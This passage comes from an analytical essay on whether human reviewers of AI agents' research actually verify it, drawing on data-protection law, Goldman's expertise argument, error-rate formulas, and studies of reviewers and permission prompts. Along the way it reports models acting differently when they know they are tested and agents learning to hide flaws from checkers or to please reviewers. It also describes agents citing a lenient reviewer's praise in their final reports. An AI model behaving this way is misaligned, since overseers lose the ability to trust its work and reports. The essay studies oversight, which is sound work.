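The ICO wants reviewers to meet the criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and wants organisations to record how the human took part. Ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked, which would rule out verifiers who only inspect a sample of results after the agents have moved on. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, so the people who wrote the scoring rubric for Anthropic's agents in April would not be involved in the verdicts on particular attempts. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and a machine applies the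 rule, a human made the decision. A fixed test that a program must pass looks a lot like the shop's rule, but an AI judge weighing one experiment against another does not.

These are demanding standards, and in a draft impact assessment from May the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which the human step took place at a different company from the automated one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU judges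 whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges decided that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. They also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would owe the applicant no explanation of it, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it lacks the information.

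The judges treated the decision as made at the point where the outcome was in effect settled, and didn't examine how carefully bank staff read applications. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq points out that it is unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score.

Neither Article 22 nor the judgment applies to the made-up lab, because a new training recipe isn't a decision about a person. But the reasoning extends easily to the signing version, where the agents' reports determine the outcome and the signature adds nothing. It is harder to apply to the careful version. The staff there accept about 900 of 1,000 outputs because most of the work is sound, but someone who looked only at how often they agree with the agents might call their approval a formality too. Distinguishing them from people who sign without checking requires comparing their verdicts on sound and flawed outputs.

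### Why none of these rules settles the question

All four rules require more than a signature, but their tests differ. The OECD looks at a person's role and the time it takes, journal editors and patent lawyers look for a contribution to the content, and data protection regulators look for influence on the decision. Someone who reads an agent's report for four hours and approves it is therefore a researcher in the statistics, a doubtful case as an author, probably not an inventor, and meaningfully involved by the ICO's standard.

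The differences make sense because the rules serve different purposes. The OECD wants to compare how many people and how much money countries put into research, so it counts researchers whether or not they discover anything. ICMJE wants credit to go to the people who earned it and somebody to answer for mistakes. Patent law decides who may claim an exclusive right. Data protection law protects the applicant, who may be entitled to a human's attention even when a computer would make the better decision.

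A forecaster who asks whether AI research is fully automated wants to know if progress still depends on people, a question none of these institutions needed to answer. The regulators come closest because they care whether the human can change the result, but they don't require the change to be an improvement. A diligent checker who rejected sound outputs and accepted flawed ones would still show all five of the ICO's signs.

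## When a human check adds verification

A check adds verification only if its verdict depends on whether the work is sound. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved a version of this while studying how a layperson should weigh several experts who agree. His *Experts* (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him even if he were wrong, so their agreement is no reason to trust him more.

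An expert's belief in a claim should multiply a listener's odds that the claim is true by the probability that the expert would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would believe it if it were false. When a second person agrees, the listener multiplies the odds again by the corresponding ratio for that person. A blind follower agrees with the expert whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same holds for someone who goes along with the expert only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls this person a "non-discriminating reflector".

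In the 100-person lab, the agent that reports a result is the expert and the person who accepts it is the second voice. Staff who sign without reading are blind followers. Their signatures are right 90% of the time, because 900 of the 1,000 outputs are sound, but they add no verification. Goldman makes the same point about a guru's followers, who are exactly as reliable as the guru but add nothing.

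### The error that remains

We can quantify the argument with three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are flawed before anyone checks them. The catch rate, d, is the share of flawed outputs that the checker rejects. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of sound outputs that the checker rejects.

Researchers who study checking use the same quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat a person overseeing an AI system as a detector trying to pick out a signal, here an inaccurate or unfair output. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system to filter AI-generated scientific results before experts see them. It is designed to reject as many invalid results as possible while keeping the false-rejection rate under a fixed limit, since valid solutions to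 hard problems are rare and wrongly rejecting one is a serious loss.

Flawed outputs that get past the checker make up e(1 − d) of everything the agents deliver, and sound outputs that get past make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The residual error rate is the flawed share of what the lab accepts:

residual error rate = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If d equals f, they cancel, leaving e / [e + (1 − e)], which equals e. An approval unrelated to soundness therefore leaves the lab as confident as it was before.

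The example so far has assumed that the lab's careful staff stop nearly all flawed outputs, which is generous. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted. Suppose instead that the staff catch 60% of flawed outputs and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. Each week they reject 60 of the 100 flawed outputs and 45 of the 900 sound ones. They accept 895, of which 40 are flawed, so the residual error rate is about 4.5%. In Goldman's terms, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.40, so an approval multiplies the odds that an output is sound by about 2.4.

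Other kinds of checker do worse on the same 1,000 outputs.

| Checker | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Outputs accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejects one in 20 at random | 5 | 45 | 950 | 10% |
| Checks carefully | 60 | 45 | 895 | 4.5% |
| Rejects 60% of everything | 60 | 540 | 400 | 10% |
| Favours flawed work | 5 | 540 | 455 | 20.9% |

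The checker who rejects 60% of all work, sound and flawed alike, catches as many flaws as the careful checker and looks stricter, but the work the lab accepts is no better than what the agents delivered. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates, reasons and time spent as evidence of real oversight, and warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign. The checker who favours flawed work is diligent but mistaken, and could still satisfy Britain's data protection regulator. Such a checker could exist if, for example, wrong results tend to be more exciting than right ones and the checker likes exciting results.

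The number of correct verdicts barely distinguishes the careful checker, who judges 915 of 1,000 outputs correctly, from the signer, who judges 900 correctly. When most work is sound, a person can score well by approving everything, so a lab has to measure the catch rate and the false-rejection rate separately.

### What an approval rate can and cannot prove

Any lab that records its decisions knows its approval rate. That number alone puts a ceiling on the catch rate. The share of outputs that checkers reject is 1 minus the approval rate, and it consists of flawed outputs, e × d, plus any sound ones they reject by mistake. The flawed rejections can't exceed the total, so:

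d ≤ (1 − approval rate) / e

If the lab's staff approve 99% of outputs, they reject ten a week. Even if all ten are flawed, they have caught only 10% of the 100 flawed outputs, and 9.1% of what they accept is wrong. At 95% approval, they could have caught at most half. At 90%, they could have caught all 100, but someone who rejected every tenth output without looking would have the same approval rate. A very high approval rate can therefore show that a check is weak, but no approval rate can show that a check is strong.

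People may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is good. If the agents got only one output in 100 wrong, a 99% approval rate would be consistent with catching every flaw. But to know whether that is the case, a lab needs an estimate of the agents' error rate from a source other than the checkers. An estimate based on the checkers' own rejections would be circular. For the signers, who reject nothing, it would be zero however many mistakes the agents made.

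Establishing a low error rate takes many careful checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a standard statistical result that if k audited outputs contain no flaws, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 audits in a row without a flaw. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second AI model rejudged 40 verdicts from a test of AI code review and agreed with all of them, which still allowed a disagreement rate of up to about 7%. The paper does not call this verification, because two models may make the same mistakes.

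A lab can measure its checkers' catch rate by planting errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used real papers in astrophysics and machine learning. For each field, it prepared 45 copies with inserted errors to measure detection and 15 clean copies to measure false alarms. The reviewers were AI systems, but a lab could add similar copies to the work its staff check each week. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agents' own, though, in which case the test would overstate the catch rate.

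Another method is to recheck work that people have already accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI, to look for rubber-stamping, and requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies track defects in randomly selected AI-generated outputs, along with what kind of human review each output received and when each defect was found. Comparing defects across kinds of review could mislead if a company sends its riskiest work to its best reviewers, and that work then has more defects than work nobody read. Assigning outputs to reviewers at random would fix that.

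This kind of audit takes weeks to give a clear result. If someone re-examines 50 accepted outputs a week and finds every flaw, they will find about five in the signing version of the lab and about two in the careful version. One week's results could easily be reversed. After ten weeks the expected totals are 50 and 22, and the two versions look plainly different, which they don't without an audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do research, concludes that a record of accept and reject decisions gives no evidence that a person told good work from bad.

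A high approval rate can simply mean that the agents' work is good, and a checker who would reject a flawed output is verifying even in a week when none arrives. This checking is also research, just as repeating someone's experiment and getting the same answer is research, but it matters less when flaws are rare. If one output in 1,000 is flawed, a checker who catches 60% of the flaws lowers the error rate from 0.1% to 0.04%, which would barely affect the lab's progress. A checker who would have approved the flawed output too is not verifying, even if the agents' work is good.

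### Reading the AI's account of its own work

Some checkers will fail however hard they try, because they can't see the flaw. Suppose the agent that reported the 5% saving in computing power tuned only the new recipe and didn't realise that this mattered. In its one-page summary, it gives the saving and calls the comparison fair, just as it would if the comparison had been fair. A person who reads only that page will approve the sound and flawed versions equally often, so d equals f for this type of flaw.

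Now suppose that 20 of the week's 100 flaws do show in the summaries, perhaps as figures that don't add up. An excellent reader rejects all 20. The reader can't tell the other 80 flawed outputs from sound ones and rejects 5% of each, which removes four more flawed outputs. The lab then accepts 76 flawed outputs and 855 sound ones, a residual error rate of 8.2%. Reading the summaries for twice as long would not lower this rate, because they contain no sign of the remaining flaws.

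Ding and colleagues argue in their survey that a human check is only as strong as the layer it can observe. They describe an experiment in which people gave an AI coding agent feedback after seeing only its program's output. The agent never fully completed a task. Many different faults can produce the same output, so the feedback couldn't locate the cause, and the work got back on track only when the code became visible. The survey also examined what 24 runnable research systems had made public. It found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. An outside checker could therefore often read the program but not reproduce the run behind the claim.

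Goldman's analysis indicates how a checker can avoid relying only on the agent's account. The checker can gather separate evidence, for example by rerunning both recipes, or start from the agent's reasons and look for objections the agent never considered, such as whether it tuned the old recipe. Either way, the checker could reject the claim when the agent wrongly believes it. Reproducing and criticising make this possible by design, while reading and approving does so only if the reader has enough material to work with and uses it.

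Asking a second AI system to read the report helps less than it seems to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. A person who passes on such a panel's verdict inherits the blind spots of both the panel and the first agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having the person form a judgement before seeing the AI's. In the lab, a checker could look at the raw results and write down a conclusion before opening the AI's summary.

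This kind of checking starts to look like doing the research again. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that when an AI system takes over a person's analysis, meaningfully verifying the result requires replicating the analysis, so the promised time savings disappear.

For much AI research that is too pessimistic, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that human verification grows with output, except for work that a machine can check, such as code with tests or mathematics with formal proofs. Rerunning two training recipes takes computing power but little of the thought needed to find the better one. The argument is stronger when the checker must decide whether an experiment measured the right thing. Rerunning a badly designed comparison gives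 the same wrong answer, and a formal proof can be valid for a statement that doesn't express the researcher's claim.

### What a check is worth

Checkers can verify the work and still cost the lab more than they save. Let C be what a flawed output costs the lab if it is accepted, B the benefit the lab loses when a sound output is rejected, and T the cost of the reviewer's time per output. Compared with accepting everything, a check is worth, per output:

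net value = e × d × C − (1 − e) × f × B − T

For the careful staff over a week, this comes to 60C − 45B − 4,000 hours. If rejecting a sound result wastes the equivalent of 20 hours of staff time, the check breaks even when a flawed result wastes about 82 hours. A mistake that sends one colleague in the wrong direction for a week wastes roughly half of that, so spending four hours checking each output would be too much for small findings. A mistake that gets into the training recipe for the next big model could waste vastly more. The signers spend under three hours and prevent nothing, so their check has a slightly negative value.

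*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also includes the cost of redoing work after a check finds an error. C should therefore be the harm the check prevents minus that cost.

The formula can give a positive value to a check that takes no skill. A person who rejects one output in 20 at random stops five flawed outputs and 45 sound ones, which has positive value if a flawed output does more than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. Random rejection would then beat accepting everything, but the average output would do the lab more harm than good, so the lab should reject all 1,000. A check is worthwhile only if it beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything, since neither policy takes any skill.

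In Lijo's model, checking takes more time than it saves when the AI's error rate is below a threshold. This threshold is the average time needed to find a flaw, divided by the difference between the time lost downstream if the flaw is missed and the time needed to repair it. If finding a flaw takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. As long as the AI's error rate is above that, a person who checks the optimal amount lets flaws through at a constant 0.85%. Improving the AI therefore shortens the checking but doesn't improve the final work. Once the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, it makes sense to stop checking, but proving that it has fallen that far takes 352 clean audits in Lijo's example. The model relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the chance of finding a flaw follows a particular curve, and it leaves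 out sound work that the checker rejects.

Stopping a check too early does more harm than stopping too late. Lijo tested this on an AI model that had to check the figures in short financial briefs against company filings. When he told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the model was given the true rate. One AI model's behaviour is weak evidence about people, but Lijo's theoretical model also predicts that anyone who trusts the AI too much will spend less time checking and leave more flaws in the work.

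The cost of checking relative to producing therefore matters as much as the error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which studies regulated firms, finds that an AI tool can pay for itself even when people review every output, if reviewing is much cheaper than producing, as with copying fields out of documents. The tool doesn't pay for itself when reviewing costs nearly as much as making the decision. AI research includes both kinds of work, so a lab that spent the same four hours checking every output would spend too long on some and too little on others.

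### The inspector's presence and the signer's name

People sometimes defend light checking by arguing that the expectation of a check improves the work. Taxpayers who expect an audit fill in their forms more carefully, even though most of them are never audited. AI agents may respond to inspection too. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. This makes tests less reliable, but it suggests that the prospect of inspection can have an effect.

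Signers who approve everything are a poor deterrent, however. The lab accepts a sound output with probability 1 − f and a flawed one with probability 1 − d, so doing sound work raises the chance of acceptance by d − f. The same difference makes an approval informative, and it is zero for these signers. Agents that learn from the lab's verdicts would learn nothing from their signatures. The signers could deter only agents that didn't know they approve everything, and an agent that can read the lab's approval records would find out quickly.

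Real checkers do provide an incentive, but the agents may adapt to it in the wrong way. Ding and colleagues warn about this in systems where one AI writes papers and another reviews them. If training rewards the writer for pleasing the reviewer, the writer learns to produce whatever the reviewer likes, such as confident phrasing or a familiar structure, and its papers may not become more correct. Human checkers have preferences too, so the same could happen with them. Suppose the lab trains its agents on the staff's verdicts until the staff stop finding flaws. The agents may have learned to avoid the 60 mistakes a week that people used to catch, leaving only the 40 that people always missed. Or they may still make all 100 and have learned to present the 60 so that nobody notices them. The staff reject no flawed outputs in either case, so the lab would need an independent audit to find out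 which has happened.

Deterrence that works lowers e, the error rate before the check, but it isn't verification. Approving a particular output still adds no information unless the checker can tell good work from bad. Whether deterring errors counts as research depends on what the checkers do. Checkers whose verdicts teach the agents to do better experiments help shape the research, much like the people who wrote the scoring rubric for Anthropic's agents. Someone whose mere presence keeps the agents careful is more like an exam invigilator, who may well affect the results but doesn't answer any of the questions.

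The other defence is that a signature makes somebody responsible. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI systems could check their own work perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. This is a serious reason to keep people involved. If a flawed safety result leads to an accident, the public is entitled to an answer from someone who can give one. The law may also require a company to have an authorised person approve a step.

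But understanding is part of that requirement, and the signers don't meet it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "illusion of human control" that arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Its standard for oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and a signature alone doesn't achieve that. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the practice of describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe without examining what the human does.

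Accountability can lead to verification, because a person who would lose their job over a bad result has a reason to read the work. If they do, their catch rate rises and their approval becomes some evidence that the work is sound. This checking verifies the work and counts as research, while the threat of dismissal only explains why it happened. If the signer answers for the result but doesn't read it, the same 100 flaws remain, though the lab has someone to blame for them.

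Legal authority to approve a result does not by itself make someone a research worker. If a lab may not use a result without an authorised signature, its research would stop if nobody signed, but it would also stop if nobody paid the electricity bill. A person who supplies only permission is in the same position as the grant administrators whom the OECD leaves out of its count.

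## What human reviewers of AI research have caught and missed

Few studies have compared how checkers treat sound and flawed AI work, although only that comparison shows whether their approval is evidence that the work is sound. Many studies also mix steering agents with judging their finished work. A researcher who interrupts an agent halfway through a task and redirects it changes what the agent produces, while the staff of the 100-person lab only approve or reject finished outputs. Someone could be good at steering agents and poor at judging their results, so evidence about steering can't settle whether checkers add anything.

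### Steering agents while they work

OpenAI found that, over six months of 2026, a researcher stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that its agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. It counted every intervention equally, whether it rescued the task or reminded the agent of a file name. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those the classifier couldn't decide. People clearly still contribute to much of the longer work, but they do so by redirecting the agents. The figure doesn't measure whether anyone checked the finished results.

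According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models and found that experienced users of its coding agent tend to stop approving each step. Instead, they interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions is also about steering. The best model won 64% of comparisons at moments where the researcher had taken a detour, and models won about 20% where the researcher had chosen well. At those rates, a model would win most comparisons only if more than about two thirds of all moments were bad ones for the researcher (0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) exceeds 0.5 when w, the share of bad moments, exceeds 0.68). Both sets of moments are biased, though, because Anthropic picked them knowing how the researcher's choice had worked out. Almost any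 alternative looks good next to a known mistake and poor next to a known success, so a random sample would give a fairer comparison. It would also help to know whether researchers can tell when they are about to go wrong, because then they could defer to the model at those moments and overrule it at the others.

A randomised trial at Yale seems to show that people lower the quality of good AI work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave each access to one of 13 AI models or to none. The tasks averaged about 26 minutes and included revising a financial report and analysing a statistical test. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

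On the analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali then had the models do the same tasks alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But the grades of people working with AI stayed around 4.35 whichever model they had, so people did better than models that scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone and worse than models that scored 5 to 6.

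But the participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot's help, rather than reviewing its work, and could rewrite anything it gave them. A checker who can only say yes or no cannot turn a 6 into a 4, and can at worst reject the 6. The pay scheme may also have affected the results, since nobody earned more for a 6 than for a 5. The trial is better evidence about critics and co-authors, whose comments change the work, than about the staff of the made-up lab.

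As one explanation, Merali suggests that people can improve only outputs slightly better than what they would have produced themselves. If so, a checker whose own work earns a 3.5 may struggle to see what separates a 5 from a 6. The trial didn't ask participants to rank finished answers, so it doesn't show whether they would have recognised the best ones.

### Judging finished research

The two AI-written papers that human experts rejected came from an experiment much closer to pure checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The agents couldn't look up the answers because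 neither paper was public. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times during the runs, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. None of this was scientific advice, so the reviewers were judging research the agents had done themselves.

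The faults they found were in the reasoning. One agent had to design a method for detecting when a model's input data has drifted from its training data. After a few signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent studied a handful of personality traits in language models, and its reviewer said the traits appeared hand-picked. The engineering was fine. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results, so a checker who only reran that code would probably have passed both papers.

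It's less clear that the human reviewers caught anything an AI reviewer would have missed. Each agent could send its finished paper to a second AI system that saw only the paper and a review form, and in about fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never accepted a draft. Its final reviews raised many of the human reviewers' objections, including the hand-picked traits and the overconfident conclusion. But the humans singled out the fatal problems, while the AI reviewer listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. In *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, Buntz (2026) reports that the AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for a paper that the human expert rejected outright.

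In the made-up lab, where a verdict is a single word, that difference would disappear because the AI reviewer and the human expert would both have said no to both papers. The human's better sense of what mattered would have helped only if it had reached the agent in time to change the work, and that would be steering.

One external reviewing tool was less strict and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its praise in their final reports, so a person who read only those reports would have had an overly favourable picture.

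Since both papers were bad, the experiment couldn't measure false rejections. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the AI reviews recognised quality or rejected everything, and the same is true of the human reviews. The sample was also so small that a reviewer who caught only 22% of bad papers would catch both 5% of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. According to Buntz, members of the core team had also publicly doubted that AI systems would soon improve themselves. But the reviewers did credit the agents with good literature reviews and a few interesting minor findings, which someone determined to reject everything might not have done.

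Clune and his co-authors submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a machine learning workshop, where they were among 43 under review. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. They passed one of the three, and the other two fell short. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and agreed that one was good enough for the workshop, but judged none good enough for the main conference. The workshop reviewers therefore did distinguish among AI-written papers, but people had already chosen the three from a larger pool, partly by checking that the code ran and implemented the stated idea. The system's raw output might have been easier to reject.

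The same paper includes a rarer estimate of how often human reviewers accept bad papers and how often they reject good ones. In 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. If the second committee's decisions are taken as correct, the first rejected 83% of the papers it should have rejected and 52% of the papers it should have accepted. Clune's team also tested an AI reviewer on papers submitted to another conference in 2025, using the conference's own decisions as the standard. It rejected 48% of the papers it should have rejected and 17% of those it should have accepted. The human committee and the AI reviewer both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of their success rates on good and bad papers. Random guessing would score about 50%.

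With the committee's error rates, the made-up lab's staff would reject 83 of the 100 flawed outputs each week and 468 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 449 outputs they accepted, 17 (3.8%) would be flawed. That share is slightly lower than with the careful staff assumed so far, who caught 60% of the flawed outputs and rejected 5% of the sound ones, but the lab would lose more than half of its sound research. Ignoring the staff's time, the strict check would be better than accepting everything only if a flawed output did more than 5.6 times as much harm as a sound one did good.

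A conference has a reason to be that strict, because limited space forces it to turn away decent papers. A lab could use every sound result it gets, so its staff might make fewer false rejections. The second committee's decisions aren't a perfect standard either, since both committees could have missed the same flaws. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments without verifying every line.

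### Judging finished code

Researchers have a better standard for comparison in software, where automated tests can show whether a program works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares human judgement with the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, each with tests that a proposed fix must pass. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from three of the projects involved. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them.

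METR estimated that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed an automated check, even after adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers. They objected to some fixes because they were badly written or broke the project's conventions, and to others because they damaged code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. In the last two cases, the maintainers caught real errors that the automated check had missed.

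To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. If the original decisions were right, the false-rejection rate was 32%, more than six times the rate assumed for the example lab's careful staff. With that rate and the same 60% catch rate, the staff would reject 288 sound outputs a week instead of 45. They would accept 612 sound outputs and 40 flawed ones, and the residual error rate would rise from 4.5% to 6.1% because the same 40 flawed outputs would make up a larger share of the accepted work.

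The 32% probably overstates how often the maintainers were seriously wrong. On average, they judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to acceptable, so they were probably asking for finishing touches in many of the rejections. In a lab whose checkers can only say yes or no, such a request would count as a rejection.

The maintainers rejected AI fixes much more often than human ones without knowing which was which, so their verdicts must have depended on something in the fixes, unlike those of a signer who approves everything. But part of what they detected was style, and a lab that only wanted to know whether a result was true might accept a clumsy but working fix. By that standard, some of their rejections were mistakes. METR also cautions that the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some old fixes, and that the AI systems had no chance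 to revise their work after criticism. The newest model tested dated from 2025, and the human fixes averaged only 17 lines, far shorter than most research code.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid fix had failed. Human review was therefore much more useful for fixes that had passed the tests than for those that had failed. A lab with limited staff could have people review only work that has passed the automated checks.

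An AI system at Anthropic now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. When Anthropic ran the system on old changes, it found that the system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of them.

This result is weaker evidence against human checkers than it seems. Anthropic looked only at bugs that had caused incidents, which excludes every bug an engineer caught in time. People would score zero on such a sample however good they were. The analysis also leaves out how many harmless changes the tool would have flagged, and how many bugs engineers would catch that the tool misses. The second number would show whether people still add anything after the AI's review.

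The result does support using both staff and AI reviewers. If the 40 flaws that the lab's careful staff miss each week resembled Anthropic's bugs, and an AI reviewer caught a third of them without rejecting more sound work, the residual error rate would fall from 4.5% to about 3%. About 27 flaws would still get through, so the AI reviewer would add to the staff's work without replacing it.

Outside such studies, many projects don't have a second person check AI-written code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers 268 changes by AI agents that public software projects accepted in July and August 2026. It leaves out small personal projects, where people often approve their own work. Someone other than the author reviewed 45.5% of the changes, which contradicts Amplifying's headline for the finding, "Most merged agent work still passes a human". Nearly all changes from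 GitHub's Copilot agent had a human reviewer, while users of OpenAI's Codex and the rival agent Devin accepted most changes without one.

These figures don't measure how closely anybody read the code, and the developer who ran the agent may have checked an "unreviewed" change carefully. The sample is also small and excludes companies' private code, where most AI research happens.

### Approving an agent's actions

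Claude Code provides data on approvals given in seconds, because by default it used to ask its user's permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove that they aren't reading the requests, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, perhaps because a plan is readable and a bad one would waste their time. However, rejecting a plan is steering rather than checking, since the work hasn't begun.

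To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

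Anthropic didn't measure how often the testers refused safe commands. As a rough guide, suppose they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse all requests. An approval would then multiply the odds that a command was safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. Late in a session it would multiply them by about 1.02, barely more than the 1 for someone who approves everything without looking.

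Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so adding the testers' decisions would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The analysis of old bugs had no comparable figures.

Anthropic was announcing auto mode as the new default and had a commercial reason to show that it does better than people. The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, and they might have been more careful on their own projects. Some evidence from real use is consistent with the trial. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those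 in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Deciding whether a command is safe to run is also a different task from deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion. A permission request interrupts someone in the middle of a job and encourages a quick click, whereas the careful staff of the hypothetical lab have four hours per output and no other work. Still, the decline over a session suggests that the lab can't count on them to take as much care with the fiftieth small approval as with the first. Splitting research into many small outputs, each with its own signature, would probably make that decline worse.

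### Measuring both kinds of error

The studies differ greatly in which of the two error rates they measured and in how they determined what was sound. The last column applies each pair of rates to the made-up lab, where 10% of outputs are flawed before checking.

| Checker | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | What settled which work was sound | Residual error rate in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
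| NeurIPS committee | 83% | 52% | A second committee | 3.8% |
| Clune's AI reviewer, on 2025 papers | 48% | 17% | The conference's decisions | 6.5% |
| Paper authors, in Kirgis and colleagues | 2 of 2 papers | No sound papers to test | The same authors | Unknown |
| METR's maintainers | Unknown | 32% | The projects' original decisions | Unknown |
| Claude Code testers | 13.6% | Not measured; 3% assumed | Anthropic, which planted the commands | 9.0% |

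Only the first two rows have both rates, and those reviewers were judging papers written by people. None of these studies gave human checkers a mix of sound and flawed AI research whose quality was known in advance. The careful staff's 60% and 5% are therefore still assumptions, and a lab's real rates could be much better or much worse.

The table also shows why such a study is hard to run. Three of its rows treat an earlier human judgement as correct, so they measure how closely reviewers agree with other reviewers or with past decisions. A reviewer who spotted a flaw that everybody else had missed would be marked wrong. Kirgis and colleagues had no outside standard, since the authors' verdicts were the result. Only the planted commands were indisputably bad, and Anthropic had made them easy to recognise. The flaws that matter most in research, such as an unfair comparison that nobody thought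 to question, are hard to plant because whoever plants them has to think of them first.

The time checkers had varied as much as their results. The researchers who rejected both agent papers had worked on the questions for months, and Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes days. The testers who let dangerous commands through were clicking past a prompt. The studies also differed in their people, tasks and standards, so nobody can say how much of the gap in results comes from time. But the best evidence that human checking works comes from a kind of review that a lab producing 1,000 outputs a week could not afford for every one.

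## How review time limits the speed of research

Careful checking takes a person hours or days, and faster AI agents don't shorten it. If a lab requires this checking, it can speed up its research only by a limited amount, even if AI does everything else almost instantly. The limit depends on how much of the original work was review and whether the lab finds ways to check less.

### Amdahl's law

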